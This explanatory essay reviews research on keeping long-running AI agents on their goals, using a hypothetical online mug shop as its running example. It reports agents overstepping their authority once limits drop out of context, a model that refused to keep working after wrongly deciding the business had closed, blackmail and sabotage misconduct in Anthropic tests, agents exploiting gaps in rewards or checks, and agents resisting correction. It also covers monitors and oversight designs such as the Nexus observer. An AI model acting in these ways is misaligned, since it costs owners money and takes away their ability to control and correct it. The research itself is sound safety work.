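
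Ying and colleagues help explain the gap. In simulated office and technical work, they varied whether the agent could still see the limits on its authority and whether it had a chance to exceed them. When agents had the chance, they exceeded their authority in 55% of runs without the limits in view and 9% with them. When they had no chance, the rate was zero. In four of the riskier kinds of work, the rate was 87% when the summary omitted the limits and zero when it kept them. The researchers removed the limits themselves, so these figures indicate what may happen after the limits are lost, not how often summarising removes them.

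Chen's sessions always end with an invitation to break the rule, while a programming agent may never need the internet again. The shop is more like Chen's test because its customers ask for discounts all the time. If the agent lost the rule, it would soon have a chance to sell below cost.

### What pinning leaves undecided

Pinning keeps text in the model's context, but someone has to choose which text to pin. If the owner writes "no discounts this weekend", a scaffold that pins the sentence without its date could stop the agent from giving discounts for the rest of the month. Wang and colleagues instruct their small model to check whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later, and to discard doubtful cases. Their retention figures measure how many lasting constraints the model caught, but not how many temporary instructions it stored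 by mistake.

Pinned rules also need updating. Suppose the owner decides on day 20 that the agent may sell chipped mugs for $5. The extractor in *Lost in Context Compaction* can add this to the list, but it can't remove or revise the earlier rule, so the agent has to work out that the new rule is an exception to the earlier one. A scaffold that replaced old rules with new ones might delete the general rule. Someone also has to end the exception once the chipped mugs have sold out.

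Two rules may conflict even if both are current. The owner might have told the agent never to sell below cost and, in another message, to match any competitor's price. If a competitor starts selling the mug for $7, which is below the owner's cost, pinning keeps both instructions in the agent's context but doesn't establish which takes priority. The owner could add a sentence to the goal specification to settle this, if they notice the conflict before the agent encounters it.

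The agent also needs the mug's full cost to apply the rule, and pinning the rule doesn't preserve the cost. The scaffold could retrieve the cost from a memory module, but then applying the rule correctly depends on the retrieval.

### The missing test

Salle and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks hide the damage from compaction because the goal doesn't change and the agent can recover most of what the summary left out by rereading its files. They call for tests with constraints that the agent can't recover from files, such as long sessions in which the user's instructions change. In their own study of real sessions, they measured lost instructions and later violations, but not how the losses affected the final outcome.

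In a suitable test, agents would run the shop for a month with real compactions, while an owner adds, changes and withdraws rules by message. Some copies of the agent would use ordinary summaries, some would pin the original rules, and others would pin a list the owner keeps up to date. Researchers would record every offer below cost, whether the agent had the rule and the correct cost at the time, and what it did. They would also need to count the legitimate sales it refused.

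The test should also track the agent's behaviour before each compaction. In the fund experiments, erasing a long history removed the extra drift that had built up with it. A summary that drops a week of bad sales and keeps the rule could improve the agent's behaviour, but one that describes those sales as the shop's usual practice could make the drift harder to reverse.

Such a test would have to be large if violations are rare. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the programming runs (0.3% against 0.6%) would take about 7,800 cases with the rule and as many without it, by a standard calculation, and more if cases from the same run resemble one another. A test in a shop with frequent low offers would need far fewer cases, because each offer gives the agent a clear chance to break the rule.

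## Does a story steer an agent better than a plain instruction?

A scaffold can pin a story as easily as a rule, so the shop's owner still has to decide which to write. The rule is the earlier specification, which forbids any sale below wholesale price plus shipping. The story is about a shopkeeper who lost money on discounts in the first week and has since learned to refuse them.

People who favour stories claim that a story changes what an agent does, that the change is in the direction the writer wanted, and that it lasts. There is good evidence that stories change behaviour. The evidence on direction is mixed, and the little evidence on whether the effect lasts is mostly discouraging.

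### Three games with the same rules

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games that share a structure but tell different stories. Depending on the game, the agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer tracing a computer fault, or a detective solving a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

Each game has four stages, which take the agent from classifying the problem to resolving it. At every turn the agent reads a document, talks to a character, runs a test or moves to another location. It can use each source only once per stage, so it has to be selective. Between stages, the scaffold clears the context and passes on only the agent's last answer.

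The researchers also gave the agent one of ten personas, each described in about 80 words that stayed the same in all three games. For example, one persona preferred conversation, and another read carefully and verified facts. LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played seven scenarios from each game three times with each persona, making 1,890 sessions in total.

The story made a large difference. These are the shares of GPT-4o's actions, with moves making up the rest:

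| Action | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models also talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer-fault game and tested most in the mansion game. Across the three models, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The difference was smaller for moving, and in LLaMA the persona mattered slightly more. The games weren't perfectly matched, since the computer-fault game had five characters to talk to and the others had seven, but that difference seems far too small to explain a drop in talking from 29% to 6%.

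Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and think models absorb them from training text, in which doctors consult people and engineers consult documentation. To test the idea, they predicted that a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, would produce more talking than the average of the first three. In GPT-4o it did, at 21% compared with 18%.

The researchers replaced "read", "talk" and the other verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA in 21 sessions to check that the models weren't just reacting to the words. The priors didn't weaken. In the disease game, talking rose from 31% of GPT-4o's actions to 52%, and reading nearly disappeared.

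The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less suggestible. Its stories also described the task, whereas a narrative layer describes the agent and its history. In the shop, "careful shopkeeper" would be the persona, which had less influence in this study than the setting. The setting would bring in whatever habits the model associates with shops. If those include keeping customers happy with discounts, the owner's character sketch has to counteract them.

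Within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona, but the personas' effects rarely carried over to another game. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them correctly in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Concrete words in a persona

Some personas carried over better than others. For each one, Wang and colleagues measured 16 features of the agent's behaviour and expressed each as a distance from the average for that game. They then averaged the correlations between the three pairs of games:

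consistency = ⅓ [corr(b₁, b₂) + corr(b₁, b₃) + corr(b₂, b₃)]

Here b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the persona's adjusted profiles in the three games. A score of 1 means the persona changes behaviour the same way in every game, and a score near 0 means its effects in different games are unrelated.

Personas with more behavioural anchors had higher consistency scores. An anchor is a feature of the agent's behaviour that a persona shifts in the same direction in every game, usually because the persona's description names something the agent can do. For example, "prefers conversation" corresponds to the talk action, but no available action matches "focuses on the big picture". The number of anchors explained 65% of the variance in consistency, though this is partly true by definition, because both measures are higher when a persona shifts behaviour the same way in every game.

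An experiment gives better evidence. Researchers rewrote the sociable persona, which "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", to value "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". Without the concrete words, the persona's consistency in GPT-4o fell by 95%.

That figure is less decisive than it sounds. The score fell from 0.22 to 0.01, but randomly shuffling the persona labels produced scores as high as 0.33 about one time in twenty, so the persona wasn't clearly consistent to begin with. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.04 to 0.38. The abstract rewrite is also much harder to understand, which alone could have weakened it. A second persona's score fell from 0.86 to 0.37, but that persona scored about zero in GPT-4o in the study's main results, which is hard to reconcile with a starting score of 0.86.

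Still, an owner can easily write a concrete action, such as "look up the cost before you agree to a price", instead of "be careful with money". The earlier paper *Story Shaping* (2023) also used concrete actions in the example narratives it used to teach game-playing agents. In one, the narrator collects a sword, a shield, armour and a bow before heading for the dungeon. A story like that is close to a list of steps in the first person. If a persona is effective because it contains concrete actions, then a good persona has a lot in common with a good instruction.

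### Plain instructions inside a story

Wang and colleagues also tried plain instructions, telling GPT-4o in 63 sessions to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing. The requested action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of instruction and game, often by a wide margin. The exception was testing in the mansion, where the detective story already encouraged testing.

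The instruction changed the agent's choices a lot, but the story still influenced them. With the same instruction, the gap between the games with the highest and lowest share of the chosen action was 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 points without it.

Sometimes a single sentence can stop a model from applying an unwanted prior assumption. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) describes models that read records of a game, which their prompt presented as failures to prevent. Some of the models invented a rule against repeating a position or moving to an occupied square. Many board games have such rules, but this one did not. The models stopped inventing rules when the material stated that the list of rules was complete, or when the prompt no longer assumed that something had gone wrong.

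A plain statement doesn't always change how a model behaves. In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, a developer describes telling Claude that an open-source project had no deadline and that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, but the model kept acting as if time were short. This is one person's anecdote, but it fits the idea that a familiar story, here the rush before a software release, can influence a model more than an explicit fact.

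### Does behaviour change in the right direction?

An owner wants a particular change in behaviour, and the habits that come with a story may not suit the task. Wang and colleagues say the favoured action was linked to worse results in two of their three games, but the individual figures are more mixed. In the computer game, all three models did better when they read more. In the other two games, three of the six correlations between the favoured action and success were significantly negative, one was significantly positive and two were not significant. The most negative was −0.29, for GPT-4o's talking in the disease game. Even that correlation doesn't show that talking caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck may turn to conversation.

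Stories chosen for a purpose have done better. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, used a game in which each of N agents receives 10 tokens per round and contributes some number t to a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the agents split it equally, so an agent's payoff is

π = 10 − t + 1.5 × (total contributions) / N

With four agents, each earns 15 if they all contribute everything and 10 if none contributes anything. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, it earns 21.25 and the others earn 11.25 each.

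Before the game, some agents were given a summary, about 260 tokens long, of one of eight stories about cooperation. Others were given one of two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or nothing. The researchers ran 100 five-round games for each condition, using Llama 3.1 70B. Groups that shared a story about teamwork contributed significantly more than groups with nonsense stories or the selfish instruction.

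In mixed groups, where each agent got a random text, agents with the selfish instruction earned the most and those with cooperative stories earned less. Großmann and colleagues call this a reversal. The reversal is in earnings, and the payoff formula predicts it if the stories made some agents generous towards others who were not. The shop runs the same risk, since a story about a kind shopkeeper could make the agent generous to customers who take advantage of it.

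The experiment can't show that a story steers agents better than a plain instruction, because no group was simply instructed to cooperate. The prompt also included a statement that the story influenced the agent's behaviour, which is itself a sort of instruction. Großmann and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a specific strategy could simply ask for it. They also mention preliminary results in which stories about looking after oneself produced much the same strategies as the instruction to maximise reward. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it suggests that stories and instructions work about equally well.

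Framing can also unintentionally lead an agent into serious misconduct. Anthropic suspects that Claude treated its blackmail tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one test involving sabotaged cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### When an agent believes its own story

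None of these experiments ran long enough to test whether a story keeps an agent's behavior consistent over time. The investigation games cleared the context after each stage, and the contribution game lasted five rounds. A story could also make an agent persist in an error.

*Let It Go*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a failure it calls Narrative Lock-in, in which an agent arrives at a fluent, self-consistent explanation and mistakes it for fact. The explanation then becomes part of the agent's working state and affects how the agent interprets evidence, plans and chooses actions. User corrections often fail to dislodge it. Critic modules and prompts to reflect often fail too, because they may start from the same false premise.

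Suppose sales drop in the second week because the checkout page is broken. The agent decides that customers find the mugs too expensive, and cuts the price. When sales stay low, it concludes that the cut was too small, and each further day of low sales seems to confirm its explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar in its vending-machine run when it decided that the business had closed and refused to go on.

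The researchers report reproducing and measuring lock-in under controlled conditions in eight task domains with four models. "Narrative" here means an account of events that the agent forms, so the finding isn't evidence against a story the owner writes. But if the agent updates its own narrative layer, it could easily record the mistaken explanation there. The scaffold would then give that explanation to the model at every step as part of the agent's identity.

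*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports a closely related failure, in which agents settle on one reading of the evidence early and spend the rest of the run defending it. A score based on the final answer can't show when this happened, so the paper compares a model's internal states across repeated runs. It proposes that convergence of these states is an early sign that the agent has committed to a reading.

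The remedy in *Let It Go* is an external observer called Nexus, which separates doing the task from supervising it. It has three parts:

- The Observer logs what the agent actually did. In the shop, it might record that the agent cut the mug's price twice.
- The WorldMap keeps a structured record of the situation outside the agent's context, such as 300 visitors, 40 full baskets and no completed payments.
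- The Mentor looks for claims that don't match the evidence and intervenes when it finds one. It might point out that customers who fill a basket have already accepted the price.

In preliminary results, Nexus shortened the time agents spent on a wrong path and improved their recovery. These results concern mistaken beliefs about the task. An agent that has drifted from its goal may still have its facts right, in which case the Mentor would need the goal as well as the evidence.

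An observer also needs information that the agent hasn't filtered. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own progress with those of a separate judge, measuring false signs of progress as a "mirage rate". When the measure of success was hidden, the rate was 0.56 for the agent and 0.44 for the judge. When the specification was visible, the judge's rate fell to zero but the agent's was still 0.50. The averages come from only three repetitions, but the contrast is large. A second model that reads only the shop agent's diary would probably accept the diary's explanation.

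Making agents more willing to accept correction isn't a complete answer either. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. In some of its tasks, the agent supposedly did the work before its history was compacted. A customer might wrongly insist that the $8 cost in the shop's records is a typing error. An agent that rarely gets locked in to its own account might be quick to believe the customer.

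### Keeping to a script

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested something closer to long-term steadiness. Their benchmark turns 100 film synopses into interactive stories. A narrator agent runs the story, and a player agent takes the part of one character. Each story has a list of initial facts, an ordered list of plot steps and a set of commitments, which come in three types:

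- An invariant has to stay true for part of the story, such as a character remaining undercover until someone exposes them.
- An ordering commitment requires one event to come before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal.
- An achievement is a plot goal that the story must reach, such as obtaining a piece of evidence.

The benchmark keeps its own record of the facts and updates it as the story develops. The player sees only what its character could see, and tries to skip ahead or test the limits of the story. After each reply, an auditing model checks whether the narrator has contradicted a fact, broken a commitment or ignored the player's action. A confirmed fault ends the run. The narrator succeeds if it reaches every plot goal within 100 turns without such a fault.

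Of 600 runs across six models, only 21 (3.5%) reached turn 100 without a fault, and most of those hadn't fulfilled all their commitments. Only a few runs achieved every plot goal. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, but only 42% of its runs completed 20 turns without a fault, which implies a fault in about 4% of turns. The most common fault was contradicting an earlier fact. For instance, a narrator placed a character on a bridge and later described them standing in a doorway, without explaining how they got there.

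GPT-5.2 lasted about twice as many turns as DeepSeek-V3.2 (an average of 33 against 16) but completed less of the plot (10% of the steps against 15%). *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) describes a common failure in which every turn of a story sounds good but the plot never advances. The paper's own storyteller checks for repeated choices and recycled phrases to detect this. It also plans the next turn in a fixed format instead of free prose, so even a system built to tell stories uses something more like a specification to stay on course.

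Ma and colleagues checked whether difficult players were to blame. With cooperative players, GPT-4o mini's average run lengthened from 22 turns to 46, and the number of its 100 runs that reached the turn limit rose from three to 19. None of the 100 achieved all the plot goals, compared with two before. A memory module cut the share of runs with broken commitments from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which the narrator ignored the player's action from 13% to 38%. The researchers suspect that the module's summaries described the player's actions too vaguely.

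The benchmark is strict because it ends a run at the first contradiction, which a shop agent might have repaired the next day. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the newest models. The narrator is telling a story for someone else, so the results don't show how well an agent would follow a story about itself. But they do give reason to doubt that a fluent story will stay consistent. If the shop agent added an entry to its own history every night, errors in 4% of entries would mean about one mistake a month.

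### Cases that no rule foresaw

The best argument for a story is that it can guide an agent in cases the owner never considered. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $9 for the mug if the agent adds a free tea towel that costs $3. The specification forbids a price below cost after discounts but doesn't mention gifts, so a literal reader could allow the deal. A shopkeeper who remembers losing money on eleven mugs would be more likely to see the gift as another discount.

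Training experiments give this argument some support. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal. Misconduct in three similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with an added instruction that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but it also tended to explain why. Training on these examples reduced misconduct to about 3%.

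In other experiments, the company trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AI. Adding roughly 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and none were about blackmail, so the models had applied something they learned to situations they hadn't read about.

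These results come from changing the weights, and a page of text in a prompt may not have the same effect. It is also unclear whether the narrative form was responsible. Anthropic used stories partly because a narrator can explain a character's reasons, but is unsure why they work. A specification can also give reasons. "Never sell at a loss, including through free gifts, because the shop has no savings to cover one" covers the tea towel case in a single sentence, and the reason might help the agent with the next trick.

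A model also fills the gaps in a story with whatever usually happens in stories of that kind. The shopkeeper in a children's book, for example, might well give a mug to a child who can't afford one. The models that invented a rule for their board game filled a gap in the same way.

Some practitioners argue that an identity keeps an agent going when it has no immediate task. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (2025), a post on Tim Kellogg's blog, an agent describes its standing text as "something to be, not just something to do". The post's baseline experiment left GPT-4o-mini to follow its curiosity for 30 turns and confirmed that a model with so little structure collapses. That result supports giving an idle agent some structure, but the structure could be a list of jobs rather than an identity.

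### A fair comparison

No published study seems to have compared a maintained self-narrative with a plain specification of equal length. Sophia's trial, for example, had no version without the life story. The shop could be used for such a test. Every agent would use the same model and receive the owner's specification in every prompt, and the researchers would vary only the text that follows it.

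| Version | Text after the specification on day 15 |
|---|---|
| Record | "Week 1: 11 mugs sold at a loss after discounts. Since then: cost checked before every quote." |
| Record with reasons | The same facts, plus "Losses matter because the shop has no savings." |
| Story | "In your first week you gave a discount to anyone who asked, and lost money on eleven mugs. Now you check the cost before you quote a price." |
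| Story with reasons | The same story, plus "You know the shop has no savings to cover another loss." |
| Filler | A description of the building, with no bearing on prices |

The researchers would make all five texts the same length and update them each night from the same log of events. If the agents wrote their own updates, the story might contain different facts from the record, and nobody could tell whether the form or the facts had caused any difference in the results. A later version could let the agents write the updates, since designs like Sophia's depend on stories the agents write themselves.

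Customers would make ordinary low offers throughout the month, and the researchers would check whether sales below cost became more common. They would also include offers that the specification doesn't cover, such as the free tea towel, and write down the owner's preferred answers in advance. Narrative would have a real advantage if the story worked better than the record of the same facts. If both versions with reasons worked equally well and better than the other three, the improvement would be due to the reasons.

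To test for lock-in, the researchers could plant a false statement in some copies of the record and the story, such as that a mug costs $6.50 including shipping. A few days later, the agent would receive an invoice for $8. The researchers would then count how many mugs each version sold for $7 after the invoice arrived, and check whether the agents with the correct figure kept it when a customer told them it was wrong.

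## Who should set, hold and change the goal?

A pinned specification, a price check and a well-trained model might all stop the shop agent from selling mugs at a loss, but they put different people in charge of the agent. The owner can rewrite the specification at any time, whoever runs the scaffold decides what the price check allows, and only someone who can retrain the model can change its weights. Choosing between these methods therefore partly means choosing who should have that power, which can't be settled by comparing test scores.

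### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026) takes its name from Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate. The paper uses "Cartesian" for agents that combine a learned model with an engineered runtime, or scaffold, and makes no claim about minds. The Cartesian cut is the boundary between the model and the runtime, which only text or other symbols can cross.

Brains have no such boundary. Circuits in the spinal cord keep an animal upright while circuits elsewhere choose between actions, and the two constantly exchange signals. In animals, prediction evolved because it helped with control. A language model learns to predict text first, and developers add control afterwards, so the runtime has to put its information into text before the model can use it. If the shop's runtime holds five conflicting shipping bills for a mug but sends the model only their average,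 the model gets no sign that the cost is uncertain.

The cut also has advantages. Human writing records the results of skilled work, so the model starts with good information about how people divide up tasks and follow procedures. Every action crosses the boundary as text, so developers can log, check or block it there.

Developers can keep this arrangement (which the paper calls a Cartesian agent), move control to people (a bounded service) or move it to the model (an integrated agent). The shop examples are illustrations.

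| Pathway | Where control sits | In the shop | Gains | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | The model recommends prices and the owner sets them | Help with planning and checking, from a system that doesn't act by itself | Bad or manipulative advice, and people who rely on it too much |
| Cartesian agents | Shared between the model and the runtime | The model sets prices and the runtime blocks any below cost | Quick to build, and easy to log and adjust | Sensitivity to the runtime's details, information lost at the boundary, errors that build up |
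| Integrated agents | Mostly in the model | The model decides when to check a cost, ask the owner or stop | Steadier independent work and better adaptation to results | Hard to inspect or restrict |

A bounded service can still influence what happens through its advice. An owner who has accepted 50 sensible prices may approve the next one without reading it, a habit known as automation bias, and the service would then effectively be setting the price.

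Integrated agents are harder to build because they need a lot of varied experience of acting in the world, which is expensive to collect. Training on results can also teach an agent to exploit gaps in its reward or in the runtime's checks. A price check would still limit the damage, but it couldn't make up for a model that had learned to look for ways around it.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* doesn't recommend a single pathway. There would be less reason to move control into the model if Cartesian agents could work steadily for long periods whatever the details of their runtime. Integrated agents would be easier to accept if methods of auditing them improved as fast as they became more autonomous.

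### How much does the wrapper matter?

The paper claims that small changes to an agent's wrapper can substantially change its behaviour. The wrapper includes prompt templates, tool formats, the way the runtime writes out memories, and the rules for retrying and stopping. If the claim is right, a routine software update could make the shop agent less likely to stick to its goal, even if nobody changed the goal. A minor fix could also unlock abilities that earlier safety tests had missed.

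Some comparisons show that the scaffold has a large effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of coding tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. But most of these comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, and an unchanged agent's score can vary by several points between runs.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a rerun. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

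OpenCode was an exception with two models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

Whole scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so these results are weak evidence about small changes. Liu and Han cite two studies that come closer to testing small changes. In one, 35 consecutive releases of a scaffold brought no significant improvement. In the other, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Most updates may therefore be harmless, but an occasional bad connection may severely impair the agent.

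Stronger models also seem less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much its scores varied across seven scaffolds. The best model's rate of fully completing tasks still varied by about nine points.

All these figures measure competence, but Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured whether agents followed rules in a simulated bank with a 40-section manual. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds. One scaffold looked up the relevant records in advance, and another was an ordinary agent loop. The other three changed that loop by making the agent search for the manual, adding a long customer history, or having a second copy of the model review each action. A case counted as correct if the agent broke no rules and did everything they required.

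Qwen3.8-flash-next got between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases right depending on the scaffold, a spread of 11.5 points, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash varied by less than two points. Qwen scored lowest when it had to search for the manual. In the four scaffolds that put the manual in the prompt, it scored between 88.5% and 93.6%. Taking the manual out of the prompt is more than a superficial change, so more than half of Qwen's spread doesn't support the claim about superficial changes. The test for whether the scaffold's effect differs between models also fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

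On this evidence, wrapper sensitivity is a problem with particular model and scaffold combinations more than a general property of Cartesian agents. An owner can't easily predict which combinations are sensitive, so it would be sensible to test the agent with some low offers after changing the model or the scaffold.

### Goals, plans and knowledge in separate systems

*Decomposing Agency*, a July 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, divides an agent into four parts, rather than the two of the Cartesian cut. To make a cup of tea, a person needs a goal (having tea), situational awareness (knowing where the kettle is), planning capacity (deciding to go downstairs and switch it on) and implementation capacity (hands and legs). One person usually has all four, but they can come from different sources. The executors of a will, for instance, supply everything except the goal.

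A shop could also be organised this way, with the owner holding the goal, a database supplying costs and stock levels, one model writing plans, and a separate program placing orders. The essay points out that a planner might produce useful plans without having goals of its own, just as people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to rob it. A planner like that would have no aim to defend when the owner changed the shop's goal.

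It may be hard to build, though. Training a system to plan well in general could accidentally give it goals, or its developer could plant one, and the system might then slant its plans to serve them. According to the essay, a planner that never suggests breaking the law is less of a concern, because that limit is unlikely to lead it to seek power.

A reader of *Decomposing Agency* objected that the parts depend on each other. Which facts an agent should notice depends on its goal, and a good plan includes ways to find things out. The reader expected parts mixed freely to work less well than parts that had developed together, but couldn't say how much less. In the shop, a separate monitor might report every sale but miss a rise in the shipping charge because it hadn't been told the goal involved cost. A co-author of the essay agreed that separation could lose efficiency, at least between observing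 something and understanding it.

Tests of models in different scaffolds conflict on how much the fit between model and scaffold matters. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style workflows in several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of tasks in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 70% in Codex. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points in another. But *SWE-Serve* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 did better in mini-SWE-agent (75.5%) than in Claude Code (69.8%), and that GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found no advantage for the developers' own scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

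Training can partly correct a poor fit between a model and its scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a system that trained the same model through different scaffolds. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex but 0.6 in its developer's own scaffold, perhaps because it already suited that one.

These studies change the runtime around a model but don't test whether a goal can be kept separate from a planner. The objection probably applies least to that separation, because the owner can pass on a goal in a few sentences, while a planner and a monitor have to exchange details constantly.

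### Stability and correction

A separate goal is easy to replace only if the agent accepts the replacement. Suppose the agent receives a message on day 15 telling it to forget about profit and clear the stock. The message could come from the owner or from a customer looking for cheap mugs. An agent that ignores all such messages resists drift, but it also resists correction, which is the danger Menon and colleagues raised. Accepting them all would let the owner correct the agent easily, but it would also let a customer hijack it just as easily.

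This is why Chen wants a trusted channel for policy changes, such as edits that only the owner's account can make. An agent can be both stable and correctable, since GPT-5.1 withstood pressure in the simulated fund and also adopted an edited goal. But an agent that nobody could correct would get the best score on a test that measures only resistance to change.

Holding to a goal also does no good if the goal is wrong. Suppose the owner forgot about shipping and set the mug's minimum price at $6.50. An agent that followed the rule could sell ten mugs a day at $7, lose $1 on each and be down $300 after a 30-day month. A steady error like this is easy to trace because every sale shows the same loss, and the owner can correct it with one edit. Such an error is much more dangerous when the harm falls on someone else or doesn't appear in the accounts.

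A persistent agent can overstep its limits as well as resist correction. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model gave up on tasks less easily but did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

A partial remedy is to write the possibility of change into the goal. *Decomposing Agency* suggests that a written goal can state when the agent should consult someone, as a manager might tell an employee when to come back with questions. The shop's specification could tell the agent to ask the owner whenever the full cost of an item changes by more than 10%, so that the agent seeks correction rather than only tolerating it.

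### How an edit spreads, and why it is hard to undo

Even an agent that accepts every authorised edit may not return to its old behaviour when the owner reverses one. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, explains this by dividing a persistent agent into five layers that can change: pretraining, post-training, self-narrative, memory and later changes to the weights. Self-narrative covers role prompts and any file that describes the agent's character. Each layer gets a score for how much trouble it causes the people overseeing the agent:

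g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. All four range from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, prevents division by zero.

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
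| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Later changes to weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values as illustrations rather than measuring them, so the ranking is a judgment, but it makes the reasoning clear. A character file changes constantly but causes little trouble, because anyone can read it and restore the old version. Memory changes less often, but a stored entry's effect on the agent is harder to see and to undo.

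The layers also influence one another, which creates what Tallam calls the ratchet problem. A new self-description affects what the agent stores in memory, and those memories keep shaping its behaviour after the owner restores the old description. Restoring it achieves less the longer the owner waits.

To test this, Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. While the second description was in force, simulated users repeatedly asked for speed, and the agent could store their requests. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 scored the agent's advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to release a software fix after minimal testing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the quick, decisive style scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the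 restoration. By this measure, the share of the change that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment is less convincing about what caused the lasting change, because the users had explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have stored and followed the same requests. Tallam didn't test that version, so the users' requests, rather than the edit, could explain some or all of the change. The test also used only one model as the agent. It does show that restoring a file may not be enough when the agent's memory conflicts with it, which fits Dabas and colleagues' finding that remembered habits can influence unrelated work.

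In the shop, the owner might allow sales at a loss for a week's promotion and restore the original specification on day 12. By then the agent may have noted that regulars pay $7 for a mug, scheduled a second promotion and promised a customer the same price next month. Restoring the original wording would undo none of this, so the owner would still have to decide whether to honour the promise and trace the promotion's other effects. The dependency records that Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed would make those effects easier to trace.

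Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes. If the shop agent updates its memory every night, checking the goal file once a month is not enough. Tallam also suggests comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline over time, since small updates can each look reasonable but add up to a large change. The owner could give a copy of the agent the same ten awkward offers every week and watch for changes in its replies.

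### Should the agent be able to edit its own goal?

If the scaffold loads an agent's self-description into every prompt, editing that description may change how the agent acts on its next step. A person who resolves in a diary to be more decisive usually changes little by the next day. Tallam therefore compares such a file to a constitution, and distinguishes permission to act from permission to become something else. The shop agent's permission to set prices doesn't imply permission to rewrite the rule that limits them.

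An agent that handles every order may be the first to notice that the rule omits shipping, so there is a reasonable case for letting it change the goal. It can also propose the correction and leave the decision to the owner, much as the State-Aware Runtime sends changes of goal through a separate check. Reviewing a proposal takes the owner a few minutes. Approving every new memory would take far longer, so most owners would let the agent write its own memories, and unapproved changes are more likely to start there than in the goal file.

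### User, developer, operator or approver

Suppose the shop's owner rents the agent from a software firm, which runs the scaffold and uses another company's model. The owner is the user, the software firm is the operator and the model company is the developer. Any of the three could have the most control over the goal, or the agent could need a person's approval for each important step.

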